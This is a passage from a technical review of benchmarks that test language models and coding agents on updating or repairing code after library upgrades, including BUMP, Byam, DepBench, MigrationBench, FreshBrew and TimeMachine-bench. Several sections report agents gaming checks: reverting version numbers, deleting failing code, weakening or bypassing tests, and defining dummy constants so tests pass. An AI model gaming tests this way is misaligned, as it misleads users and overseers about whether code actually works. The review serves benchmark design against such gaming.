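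The form of a question can hide what a model has learned. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained small models on the signatures of cyclopts, a Python library too recent to appear in their original training data. The 4-billion-parameter model fitted the signature listings closely, but when asked for a parameter by position, it named the right one only 2.7% of the time. Training on documentation had only a weak effect in CodeUpdateArena, possibly for a similar reason.

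*SE-Bench* (2026) takes the idea of invented APIs further by giving many NumPy functions new names in a made-up package. The programming tasks are deliberately simple, so a failure should mean that the model hasn't learned the package's documentation.

Most of these experiments teach a model one change, or one batch of changes, and then test it, but libraries in use keep changing. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, counted 200 API changes between pandas 1.0 and 1.5. They applied 140 invented changes to three small models with seven editing methods, including fine-tuning. Even after a single edit, many correct solutions avoided the changed API. Within five attempts, fine-tuned CodeLlama solved 40% of the problems where it had used the API before the edit, 17% by using the new version correctly and 23% by working around it.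 When the edits accumulated, most combinations of model and method solved almost no problems, even those that didn't involve a changed API.

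## BUMP: repairing code from a failed build

Benchmarks based on failed builds show the model an error message, unlike CodeSync's correction task, which tells it only that a call is wrong. Most of this work uses Java, where many outdated calls cause an error before the program can run.

### How one version number can stop a build

The Java compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, also checks that every class and method the code mentions exists and that every value has a suitable type. If a check fails, the compiler reports an error and the build stops. Python makes most of these checks only when it runs the line, so a call to a removed function can go unnoticed in code that rarely runs.

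Many Java projects use Maven, a tool that runs the whole build with one command. Maven reads `pom.xml`, a file that lists the project's libraries and their versions. It downloads the libraries, compiles the main code and then the tests, and runs the tests. The build log records each step and any errors. Changing a library's version number in `pom.xml` changes the library that the compiler checks the code against, so the build can fail even though the project's own code is unchanged.

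This happened to the open-source project biapi when a bot proposed updating JasperReports, a library for producing reports, from version 6.18.1 to 6.19.1. The new version dropped a form of the method `setLineWidth` that took a `float`, Java's basic type for numbers with a fractional part, and kept one that takes a `Float`, an object. Java automatically turns a whole number such as `1` into a `float` but not into a `Float`, so the compiler stopped with the message "incompatible types: int cannot be converted to java.lang.Float". Passing `1f` instead of `1` fixes a call like this.

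### What BUMP contains

*BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 571 such failures from 153 Java projects, including the one in biapi. The team started with 5,364 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that altered one version number in `pom.xml` and failed to build. They then built each project's code from just before and just after the change. In 628 cases the first build passed and the second failed. The team dropped 42 of these because some tests passed or failed at random, and 15 because the system configuration caused the failure.

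An old build may not fail the same way years later, because downloads disappear and tools change. Reyes and colleagues therefore stored each case as two Docker images, one that builds successfully and one that fails. A Docker image is a self-contained copy of a project with its libraries and tools. The team ran every pair three times on both Linux and Windows, with no network connection, and got the same result each time.

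| Kind of failure | Updates | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 243 | The compiler rejects the code |
| Test | 188 | The code compiles, but a test crashes or gives the wrong result |
| Enforcer | 121 | The update breaks a rule that the project sets for its libraries |
| Dependency lock | 14 | The project has locked its library versions |
| Dependency resolution | 5 | Maven can't find the new version |

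The most common compiler message is "cannot find symbol", which means that a name the code uses no longer exists. It accounts for 1,950 errors, about two-thirds of those in the ten most common categories. The API changes behind the errors are mostly removals: 139 methods, 30 classes and 25 constructors (the calls that create new objects).

In another 130 cases, the team found no matching change in the updated library because the cause was in one of that library's dependencies. More than half of the one-line edits in BUMP changed the versions of multiple libraries. A build log therefore shows what is missing, but not always which library removed it.

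### Byam: from build log to prompt

In *Byam*, Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can repair BUMP's compilation failures. Reyes also led the team behind BUMP. They excluded 78 cases that needed a different version of Java, eight in which the project treats warnings as errors, and conflicts between library versions that no change to the Java code could solve. The remaining 103 updates had a median of three errors, and 70% had errors in only one file.

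One case comes from a project called billy, which uses the Apache FOP library to produce PDF files. The update from version 1.0 to 2.2 removed a form of the method `newInstance` that took no arguments. Byam first reads the build log to find each file with errors, the messages and the line numbers. It then runs a tool called japicmp, which compares the two library versions, and keeps the differences that concern the failing call. The resulting prompt, shortened and paraphrased, looks like this:

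```text
The following client code fails:
[the whole Java class]

The error is on this line:
FopFactory fopFactory = FopFactory.newInstance();

Error message:
no suitable method found for newInstance(no arguments)
[followed by the four forms of newInstance that do exist]

The new library version includes these changes:
removed: newInstance()
added: newInstance(File), newInstance(URI), ...

Before proposing a fix, identify the API changes, compare the old
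and new versions, and plan the smallest set of edits.
```

The model returns a corrected version of the whole class. It may not change the signature of any method, and the prompt tells it not to remove code unless that code directly causes an error. It handles one file at a time and gets one attempt at each. Byam then puts the new files into the project and runs the build, including the tests. For billy, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a fix that worked:

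```java
FopFactory fopFactory = FopFactory.newInstance(new File(".").toURI());
```

In this case the compiler's message already listed the available forms of the method, so the section on API changes added little. When the message is only "cannot find symbol", that section may be the model's only source for the new name besides its training data.

#### Eight prompts and five models

Every prompt includes the code and the error message. The failing line, the API differences and step-by-step instructions are each optional, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how many of the 103 builds each model repaired.

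| Added to the code and error | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 15 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Line | 15 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 11 |
| API differences | 19 | 21 | 13 | 26 | 9 |
| Line, API differences | 14 | 17 | 16 | 27 | 11 |
| Steps | 20 | 16 | 14 | 19 | 11 |
| Steps, line | 22 | 17 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Steps, API differences | 20 | 7 | 14 | 25 | 13 |
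| All three | 19 | 18 | 15 | 28 | 11 |

The model mattered more than the prompt. With nothing added to the prompt, o3-mini repaired 24 builds, more than any other model did with any prompt. The full prompt raised its total to only 28, and there were 16 builds that it repaired with every prompt.

Averaged over the other settings, o3-mini repaired about four more builds when given the API differences, about two more when given the failing line, and about two fewer when given the step-by-step instructions. These instructions raised its score in only one of the four comparisons, although Reyes and colleagues write that the instructions help o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3 repaired about four more builds on average with the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash repaired 21 builds with the API differences but only 7 with both the API differences and the instructions. With so few builds, much of this variation could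 be chance.

Reyes and colleagues say that all the library releases came out before the models' training cutoffs, although two of the five models' cutoffs are undisclosed. The models may therefore have seen the new APIs, and perhaps the projects' own fixes, in training.

### Errors, files and builds

The study reports that o3-mini's best results were removing 78% of individual compilation errors, fixing 41% of files and repairing 27% of builds. A file counts as fixed when it has no compilation errors left, and a build counts as repaired when everything compiles and all the tests pass.

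The figures differ so much partly because a few projects have many errors. In the ChangeSkin project, an update to the SpongeAPI library caused 91 errors in 15 files. With the full prompt, o3-mini removed 86 of the errors but fixed only two of the files, and the build still failed. The table combines ChangeSkin with three invented projects that have one error each. The model fixes one of those three errors.

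| | Errors removed | Files fixed | Builds repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeSkin | 86 of 91 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| Three small projects | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 87 of 94 (93%) | 3 of 18 (17%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

ChangeSkin supplies nearly all the errors but only a quarter of the builds. A developer who wanted four working projects would have one.

The three published percentages also cover different sets of builds and come from different prompts. The 27% for builds covers all 103, while the 78% for errors and the 41% for files cover only the builds that stayed broken. The 27% and the 78% come from the full prompt, but the 41% comes from the prompt without step-by-step instructions. With the full prompt, o3-mini fixed 92 of 246 files, or 37%. Each of the 28 repaired builds had at least one broken file, so including them would raise the file rate to at least (92 + 28) / (246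 + 28), or about 44%.

The error rate also excludes new errors. In ChangeSkin, five of the original errors remained, in at most five files. Thirteen files still failed to compile, so at least eight must have contained errors that were not on the original list.

Some new errors come from the model itself. In a project called WorldwideChat, o3-mini replaced the removed method `parseEnchantment` with `getEnchantment`, which doesn't exist in the new version of the library. To account for this, Reyes and colleagues also calculate

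(errors fixed − new errors) / original errors

for each build. With the full prompt, the median was 80% for o3-mini and 0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yet Qwen had removed 60% of the original errors in the builds that stayed broken.

Macho, Stengg and Pinzger (2026) write in *Agent-based Dependency-related Build Repair* that Byam improved the repair rate on BUMP from 23% to 78%, but the two figures are measured at different levels. The 23%, from Fruntke and Krinke (2025), *Automatically fixing dependency breaking changes*, is the share of builds repaired. Byam's share is 27%.

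On the 97 updates that both studies tested, Byam with o3-mini repaired 26 builds and Fruntke and Krinke's agent repaired 19, although the agent could make up to 30 attempts at each. The Byam team credits its detailed prompts for the lead. However, o3-mini repaired 23% of the full set of 103 updates when given only the code and the error message, so the choice of model may explain much of the difference.

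### DepRepair: evidence from the library instead of the compiler

In *DepRepair*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the information needed for a repair is often in the library's release notes, not in the project. Their 95 tasks come from real pull requests that moved a project to a new major version of one of ten popular libraries. The tasks cover Java (38), JavaScript's npm packages (33), Rust (15) and Python (9). For each task, the team checked that the project's tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it.

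The team calls the dataset DepBench, but *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses that name for a different benchmark, in which the agent must find for itself which failures an upgrade causes. *VulnBump* (2026) avoids the confusion by calling the 95 tasks DepRepair, which is also the name of the method.

The model gets the old code, the name of the library and the two version numbers, but no build log or failing test, so the task is closer to code updating than to code repair. Finding the affected code may still be fairly easy, because each task supplies about ten source files and the developers' own fixes changed a median of ten.

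Yang and colleagues' method puts three kinds of information into a single prompt. The first is a set of short rules that the model condenses from the release notes and other documentation. For JUnit, a Java testing library, one rule is that `@Before` in version 4 becomes `@BeforeEach` in version 5. The second is a list, produced by a search, of the lines that use the old names. The third is a set of instructions for the type of change, such as replacing every occurrence of a renamed function.

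The team compared this with single calls that had less evidence and with two coding agents, Codex CLI running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, structured evidence | 89.5 | 82.1 |
| Agent, no release notes | 87.4 | 81.1 |
| Single call, no release notes | 82.1 | 71.6 |
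| Single call, raw release notes | 74.7 | 61.1 |
| Agent, raw release notes | 73.7 | 57.9 |

The structured prompt beat the agents by only two tasks with GPT-5.5 and one with Opus, which could easily be chance. No method could build the project or run its tests while writing a patch, which is an unusual restriction for agents. This made the comparison of evidence cleaner but removed one of an agent's main advantages, so the result doesn't show that a single call can match an agent that can run the code.

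Raw release notes lowered the score in all four comparisons, by 7 to 23 points, but documentation usually helped in GitChameleon 2.0. This may be because GitChameleon's documents described particular functions, while the notes for a major release mix a few relevant changes with many irrelevant ones.

Structured evidence didn't always help either. When Opus had the rules and locations but not the instructions for the type of change, it solved 61.1% of the tasks, ten percentage points less than with no evidence. It got the same score with only the instructions. Either part alone helped GPT-5.5 slightly.

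GPT-5.5's score without release notes weakens the claim that the decisive information lies outside the project. In 57 of the 95 tasks, the developer's fix used a name from the new API that appeared nowhere in the old code. GPT-5.5 solved 78 tasks without release notes, so it must have solved at least 40 of those 57, presumably from memory. That is plausible because the upgrades are well known, including JUnit 4 to 5 and version 2 to 3 of Vue, a framework for web interfaces. Structured evidence might help more with obscure or very recent libraries.

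Success depended heavily on the type of change. Every method in the published breakdown solved all the tasks in which only import paths had changed. The hardest tasks were those where the library's whole approach had changed, as in most of the Vue upgrades. Even the structured prompt solved only 65% of these with GPT-5.5 and 70% with Opus.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the most common failure is returning no patch, but their counts are inconsistent. For Claude Code without release notes, they report 77 solved tasks and 35 empty patches, which total 112, although there are only 95 tasks. An empty patch can't solve a task, because the team kept only projects whose tests fail without a fix.

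### What the compiler does for the model

Like the Python error in the `add_row` example, a compiler error shows that something is wrong and usually where. Adding the text of the failing line may have helped o3-mini so little because the error message already gave the line number. The model still has to diagnose and correct the error, and *ComBench* (2026) points out that one message can have several plausible fixes. For example, "cannot find symbol" might require a new method name, a different import or another library.

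The log also shows only the errors the build has reached. Maven compiles a project's main code before its test code and runs the tests last, so fixing one set of errors can reveal another. Byam's models don't get another attempt to fix these new errors, but a coding agent can rebuild after each change.

Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, tested agents on 157 of BUMP's compilation failures. For each failure, the agent had to write a small program to rewrite the outdated code, so that other projects could reuse it. The best setup, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 84 usable programs, and 66 of them repaired the project they were written for. The paper reports a fix rate of 78.6%, which counts only the usable programs. The rate across all 157 failures is 42%.

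That 42% isn't directly comparable with Byam's 27%, because the models, the tasks and the required output all differ. The larger set probably includes updates that the Byam team excluded as impossible to repair in Java code.

The researchers also tried 16 of the successful programs on other projects that the same updates had broken. The programs repaired 43 of 129. In most of the failures, the program found nothing to change because the other project used the library differently. One project's compiler errors show only the parts of an API change that affect that project.

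#### Passing the build without keeping the behaviour

A model can remove a compiler error by deleting the failing code. In billy, it could empty the method that produces PDF files, and the project might well compile. *CCrepairBench* (2025), a benchmark of compilation errors in C++, therefore requires a fix to preserve what the code was meant to do. *FreshBrew* (2025), which tests agents on moving projects to newer versions of Java, treats a drop of more than 5% in test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) as a sign that the agent has gamed the check.

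An agent that can edit `pom.xml` can take the even simpler option of restoring the old version number. Some agents in the 157-update study edited the version number, and the researchers rejected those answers. Byam's models couldn't do this because they returned only Java files.

Running the tests is a stronger check than compiling, but not every study does it. Macho and colleagues report repairing up to 83% of builds from which they had removed a library, but their builds skip the tests, partly because tests can fail for unrelated reasons. Some repairs compile but fail the tests. In the pay-adminusers project, a model fixed a compilation error by switching to a more general logging class, and a test then failed because an expected logging call never happened. The Byam team notes that such a failure may come from the model's edit or from a change in how the library behaves.

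Both repair studies use only BUMP's compilation failures, so they do not cover changes that compile but alter behaviour. Most of BUMP's 188 test failures are crashes, and only 60 of these updates made a test's check of a result fail. In one crash, the project still compiled after an update to Jackson, a library for reading and writing JSON data, but the program stopped when it ran because the new version of Jackson needed a class that was missing from another installed library.

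Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026), in *BreakGuard*, had language models write extra tests to catch such failures. In their best configuration, the new tests detected 27 of 89 breaking updates, nearly all of them crashes. For each of these updates, the project's own tests had already failed, because BUMP contains only updates that made a build fail. If a library update changes a result but no test fails, the build passes and the update is left out of the benchmark.

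## DepBench: upgrading a dependency across a whole repository

DepBench, the benchmark by Luo and colleagues, gives a coding agent a working repository and an instruction naming the upgrade. The agent has to change the library version, find what broke and fix it. The repair studies built on BUMP start later, from a build that has already failed. In practice, a developer has to make the upgrade before any error messages appear.

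### From pull request to task

The tasks come from pull requests opened by bots such as Dependabot, which propose new library versions. Luo and colleagues looked for merged pull requests in which a bot had changed the version and a person had then changed the code or tests, a sign that changing the version alone wasn't enough. They found 4,660 candidates and kept 203, of which 68 came from JavaScript's npm and yarn, 65 from Java's Maven, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust's Cargo and 10 from Python.

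One task comes from js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. Dependabot proposed moving glob, a library that finds files by name pattern, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The old version exports one object with a method called `sync`, while the new one exports a separate function, `globSync`. A developer fixed the code by changing two lines:

```javascript
// glob 8.1.0
import glob from 'glob'
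for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {

// glob 10.3.3
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The team splits each pull request into three patches. The manifest patch changes the files that record the project's library versions. The repair patch is the developer's fix, here the two lines above. The test patch holds the changed tests and their supporting files. In js-wacz, the tests also called `glob.sync` to work out how many files to expect.

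The agent sees none of these patches. Its instruction follows a fixed template that doesn't summarize the fix. The agent has an hour to work and can download packages and read the library's documentation, but the team blocked the project's own repository and pull-request pages. When the agent stops, the grader adds the test patch and runs the tests.

### Four checks on each task

A pull request that changes a library version may also contain an ordinary bug fix. To filter these out, Luo and colleagues test four combinations of the patches. Let b be the original repository, m the manifest patch, c the repair patch and t the test patch. The symbol ⊕ means "with this patch applied", and Ω is the result of installing, building and testing. They keep a task only if

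Ω(b) = pass,
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ t) = fail,
Ω(b ⊕ m ⊕ c ⊕ t) = pass, and
Ω(b ⊕ c ⊕ t) = fail.

For js-wacz, the four states are:

| glob version | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1.0 | Old | Old | Pass |
| 10.3.3 | Old | New | Fail |
| 10.3.3 | New | New | Pass |
| 8.1.0 | New | New | Fail |

The last row does the most to exclude unrelated fixes. If the developer had only corrected a bug in js-wacz, the corrected code would also work with the old glob, and the task would be dropped. Here the developer's updated code fails with the old glob because version 8.1.0 has no `globSync`.

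The checks leave two gaps. One is that they never run the old code and old tests with the new library. If a developer upgrades a library to add a feature that needs the new version, and writes a test for that feature, all four conditions hold even though the upgrade broke nothing.

The checks also never run the new tests on the untouched project. If the tests check behaviour that the upgrade doesn't change, an agent could pass by doing nothing. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) describes this as a general problem with migration benchmarks, because the original code already passes its tests.

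Luo and colleagues checked the test patches for this danger. The patch changes what the tests expect or adds new tests in 156 tasks, and changes only supporting files or set-up in the other 47. The best agent solved 42% of the 156 tasks and, by subtraction, 34 (72%) of the other 47. Those 47 may be easier upgrades, but 42% is the safer estimate of how often an agent adapts code to changed behaviour.

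### One task, three formats

The js-wacz task starts with an instruction in ordinary language. The agent also has code that works with the old version, so the task is code updating too. When the agent installs glob 10.3.3 and runs the program in Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser), it gets an error that the module has no default export. The failing code and the error message are the input for code repair.

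An agent that runs the build therefore gets information that a benchmark designer would otherwise have to put in the prompt. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 agents ran tests or builds in 161 to 193 of the 203 tasks, depending on the harness. The agents inspected the library's installed code or interface in 151 to 178 tasks, but read documentation in only 18 to 97.

Unlike a benchmark's hidden tests, the error messages an agent sees can lead it to the wrong repair, because they come from the project's existing tests, which a developer wrote for the old library version. If the upgrade is supposed to change a result, an existing test can fail because it still expects the old one, and it would then be a mistake to change the code to make that test pass.

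This probably happened in a task from the database ArcadeDB. The task upgrades TinkerPop, which runs queries in the Gremlin language. In the new version, adding 1 to the largest number that fits in Java's `long` type raises an error, but ArcadeDB's old test required a number. Two agents running GPT-5.5 added code to keep the old behaviour and failed, because the developer had accepted the new behaviour and the hidden test requires the error. TinkerPop's upgrade guide documents the change, so the agents could have found it. But the fifth of the six steps of adapting code, preserving the program's behaviour, has no single answer here.

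### Results, and the effect of the harness

Luo and colleagues ran three models in up to four harnesses, once per task. Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent, and OpenCode is an open-source one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3 | 48.8 | 39.9 | 34.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | – | 38.9 | 41.4 |
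| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1 | – | 26.1 | 28.1 |

Moving GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to Copilot CLI raised its score by 14.8 points, or 30 tasks (95% interval 8.3 to 21.0 points), a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The gain is also larger than GPT-5.5's six-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI. In Claude Code, Opus leads by seven points. A developer who chooses a model from a leaderboard that used a different harness from their own could easily pick the weaker model for their harness.

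The spread between harnesses was much smaller for the other two models, at 4.4 points for Opus and 2.0 for Gemini. "Harness" here covers more than the tools, because the set-ups also differ in reasoning settings and execution policies.

In the published breakdown, Java accounts for more than half of the 30-task gap between GPT-5.5's results in Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The model solved 22 Java tasks in Claude Code and 38 in Copilot CLI. Problems with installing libraries or starting the build appear in 38 of its failed runs in Claude Code and nine in Copilot CLI. In OpenCode, the agent more often ran out of time or never made the upgrade. These are failures to operate the project's tools, and they provide little evidence about whether the model knows the new API.

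Neither reading more documentation nor running more tests explains the differences in scores. With GPT-5.5, Codex consulted documentation in 97 tasks and Copilot CLI in 18, yet their scores differ by one task. GPT-5.5 ran tests most often in Claude Code, where it did worst.

Sixty-five of the tasks were not solved by any combination. JavaScript was especially hard. GPT-5.5 failed in every harness on half of the 68 JavaScript tasks, compared with a quarter of the Java tasks.

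### Why upgrades fail

Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled the 1,262 failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra resolved the cases where their labels differed. A run could have several labels.

| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the cause | 361 | 28.6% |
| Install or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
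| Out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |
| Error in the run itself | 74 | 5.9% |
| Tests weakened or bypassed | 71 | 5.6% |

The first two labellers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement), so the order of the top three is uncertain. The two OpenAI labellers are newer than GPT-5.5, and the team didn't test them as agents, so the 49.3% doesn't show the limit of what current models can score.

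Incomplete migration means the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. Luo and colleagues illustrate it with a Go project called renoglaab, which uses a client library for the code-hosting service GitLab. The upgrade changes the type of GitLab's ID numbers from `int` to `int64`, an integer type that always takes 64 bits. In two runs with GPT-5.5, the agents changed the code closest to the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to `int`. The hidden test, which requires a list of `int64` values, failed.

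That example is weaker than it looks because the agents' helper followed the library's migration guide. The guide, which Luo and colleagues quote, tells users to adopt `int64` or "cast it to an 'int' instead". The helper cast to `int` and failed because the developer had adopted `int64` and the hidden test checks for that choice, which the agents had no way of knowing.

Hidden tests can cause this problem whenever an upgrade has more than one acceptable result. In another task, a hidden test replaces OpenAI's client library with a stand-in built around the calls the developer used. A repair that called the library in another valid way might fail the test. The paper doesn't estimate how many failures happened this way.

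The same doubt applies to the evidence on what makes a task hard. GPT-5.5 failed in every harness on 29 of the 55 tasks whose test patches combine several kinds of change, and on 8 of the 47 whose patches change only supporting files. Test patches average 76 changed lines for the tasks it never solved and 37 for those it solved in all four harnesses. Luo and colleagues suggest that the harder upgrades require consistent changes in more parts of the project. That is plausible, and the GitLab and Gremlin tasks both involve several connected pieces of code. But a longer test patch also contains more of the developer's own decisions for an agent to match.

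### DepUpgrader

The team turned these failures into a short set of instructions for agents, called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to:

- confirm the target version in the project's files;
- read the documentation or installed code for that version, and write down each old API, its replacement and the evidence for it;
- search the project for every use of the old API, including aliases and wrappers;
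- make the smallest consistent set of edits;
- run the build and tests after the last edit, then search again for old uses.

With these instructions, the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved rose from 100 to 115 in Copilot CLI (49.3% to 56.7%) and from 99 to 105 in Codex (48.8% to 51.7%). Luo and colleagues report these as relative gains of 15.0% and 6.1%, not as percentage-point gains.

The smaller gain could be due to chance. If a fifth of the tasks changed result between the two runs, the difference would have a standard error of about six tasks. The larger gain is more convincing, but the team wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same 203 tasks. A test on new upgrades would show whether the instructions work on other upgrades too. The instructions don't help an agent that follows the migration guide and still chooses differently from the developer.

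### When the task description contains the fix

Before building DepBench, Luo and colleagues examined the upgrade tasks in *BeyondSWE*, a benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects. Of these, 178 are upgrade tasks, from 120 repositories, though Luo and colleagues give 120 as the number of tasks. The new version of the library is already installed but the project's code has not been updated to match, so the agent starts after the upgrade that broke the project. It also gets a description of the problem, written like a bug report.

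A language model wrote those descriptions from the pull requests that contain the solutions. Luo and colleagues object that the descriptions can reveal the replacement API, the files to change or the general direction of the fix, even with the obvious hints removed. An agent with that information can skip much of the work of noticing the change and finding the affected code.

The BeyondSWE team tried to prevent this. Its prompt bans the fix, internal function names and line numbers from the description, and reviewers checked for leaks. Still, one published task asks the agent to support version 1.0 of OpenAI's library and mentions that the handling of `model`, `engine` and `deployment_id` changed for users of Microsoft's Azure service. That could be a fair bug report, but the agent also learns from it where to look. Luo and colleagues don't count how many descriptions give away too much,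 so the size of the problem is unknown.

The DepBench paper reports a clearer fault in a task from the openbench project. BeyondSWE labels the task as a migration, but the pull request reorganizes the code that scores multiple-choice questions and fixes a bug in it. BeyondSWE's checks can't detect this because they only require that some tests fail before the developer's change and pass after it, which is true of any bug fix. DepBench's fourth check, which tries the fix with the old library, is designed to exclude such cases.

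The best result on BeyondSWE's upgrade tasks is 48.6%, from GPT-5.4 in Codex with a prompt that encourages web searches. With the default prompt, it solved 44.4%. These figures are close to DepBench's, but the projects, languages and models all differ, so the two formats may not be equally hard.

BeyondSWE restores every test file to its original state before scoring so that agents can't pass by weakening the tests. It also applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the environment, so installing an older library in the agent's own workspace wouldn't help.

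### MigrationBench and FreshBrew: moving Java projects to a newer Java

A benchmark can also do without a developer's solution. For *MigrationBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; another Liu team, based at Amazon) collected 5,102 Java 8 projects and asked agents to move them to Java 17. The collection is so large because nobody had to find a past upgrade of each project. Most results come from 300 of the harder projects.

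The team defines two levels of success. A minimal migration has to meet four conditions:

- the project builds and passes its tests under Java 17;
- the compiled files are in Java 17's format;
- the test methods have the same names as before;
- the number of tests that run has not fallen.

A maximal migration must also use the latest major version of each library, as of November 2024, for a list of 240 common ones.

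The second condition rules out an untouched project, and the last two guard against deleted or disabled tests. None of the conditions apply to the contents of a test, so an agent could replace a check with one that is always true while keeping the test's name and the number of tests the same.

The table gives the percentage of the 300 projects that each system migrated. All the agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRewrite is a conventional tool that rewrites code using fixed rules.

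| Set-up | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Agent told to move to Java 17 | 71.7 | 15.3 |
| Agent also told to update the libraries | – | 45.7 |
| The same, with a tool for looking up versions | – | 53.3 |
| Program updates the libraries, then the agent fixes the project | – | 53.3 |

The paper's summary reports 71.7% and 53.3% together, but the two scores come from different agents. Liu and colleagues also compare 71.7% with 15.3% and conclude that maximal migration is much harder. That comparison is unfair to the first agent because its instructions don't mention updating libraries. Adding one sentence tripled the maximal-migration score, so much of the gap came from an unstated requirement.

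The last two rows come close to comparing formats. In one, the agent chooses the new versions and adapts the code, which is updating. In the other, a program has already changed the versions and the agent fixes whatever broke, which is mostly repair. Having an error to start from reduced calls to the model by 11% here, but the success rate was the same.

The score depends heavily on the tests. When the team required only that the code compile, the minimal migration score rose from 71.7% to 97.7%. Half of the 300 projects run about eight tests or fewer, so stricter tests might lower the 71.7% score further.

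*FreshBrew* addresses weak tests by accepting only projects whose tests run at least half of the code. It has 228 Java projects that build under Java 8 and fail under Java 17. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, migrated 52.3% of them. *FreshBrew* limits the loss of test coverage to five percentage points, a threshold the team chose after examining 50 attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points. Every drop above five points came from cheating, but so did many smaller drops.

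The coverage rule catches an agent that empties a test, which MigrationBench's rules would miss, but it would not catch an agent that changes a test so that it still runs the code without checking the result.

### TimeMachine-bench: letting the calendar break the code

DepBench and MigrationBench both specify a target, whereas *TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) changes the date. It installs each project's libraries twice, using a tool that hides every Python package released after a chosen day. The first installation uses the date of the project's saved code, and the second uses 31 July 2025, with any version pins removed. Of the projects whose tests passed on the first date, 36.8% had at least one failing test on the second.

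This method needs no list of libraries or known API changes, so the team could build tasks automatically. They collected 1,145 projects. One researcher then repaired a random selection by hand and kept 100, all solvable within two hours by changing only Python code. The median repair changes two lines.

One of them contains the running example from the start. A project that checks genetic data uses `append` to add a row to a table, and updating pandas from 1.3.5 to 2.3.1 breaks that call. The researcher replaced it with `pd.concat`. The project also passes outdated arguments to `read_csv`, so the agent encounters the errors in stages.

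The format is code repair with an agent. The agent starts with the exact library versions and the log of the failing tests. It can make up to 100 calls to the model and run the tests up to ten times. Its score depends on the same tests.

The table gives results for five of the 11 models. "Precision" measures how much of the editing was necessary. Each solved task scores |H ∩ M| / |M|, where H is the set of lines that the researcher changed and M is the set that the model changed. Each failed task scores 0, and precision is the average over all tasks. The last column gives results for 100 random projects that nobody had checked.

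| Model | Solved, checked tasks | Precision | Solved, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99 | 78.0 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 54.2 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 66.8 | 51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 90 | 70.1 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 61.4 | 27 |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99% of the checked tasks, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 43.3% of DepBench. The main reasons for the gap are probably the short repairs, the filter for tasks that one person could solve, and the visible tests. Fujii and colleagues attribute part of the high score to feedback from those tests. An agent that can see the tests that decide its score can keep trying until they pass, but a DepBench agent has to guess when it has finished.

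Fujii and colleagues block any attempt to edit a test file. Some tests also needed updating, so the team applied the researcher's corrections beforehand. This is stricter than MigrationBench's rule, but it doesn't help where the tests cover little of the code. In one project, an update to the network library pysnmp had moved some constants to another module. Claude Sonnet 4 tried several places without finding them, then defined dummy constants. The tests passed, but any untested code that relied on the real values could now misbehave.

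The models were allowed to edit tests in the random projects because nobody had corrected those tests. The scores on these projects are hard to interpret. Some tasks may be impossible without going back to an older version of the library, which would lower the scores, and some models may have passed by weakening tests, which would raise them.

The harness affects the results here too. Fujii and colleagues trace much of GPT-5's low precision to one editing tool that replaces a range of lines. GPT-5 often misjudged whether the range included its last line and left a duplicate line. The code still worked, so the pass rate didn't fall. GPT-5's precision might have been much higher with a different editing tool.

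### SWE-Chain: writing the library's next version

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests the work of a library's maintainers, whereas the benchmarks covered so far test work on projects that use a library. The agent gets a Python package and a specification of its next release, writes that release, and then builds the following one on top of its own code, so early mistakes can carry over into later releases. The benchmark has 155 releases in 12 chains, drawn from nine packages that include Flask and pytest.

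Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, passing 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour after one chance to fix import and set-up errors. The average over nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 47.5% in Codex and 43.4% in OpenCode, a smaller gap between harnesses than GPT-5.5 had on DepBench.

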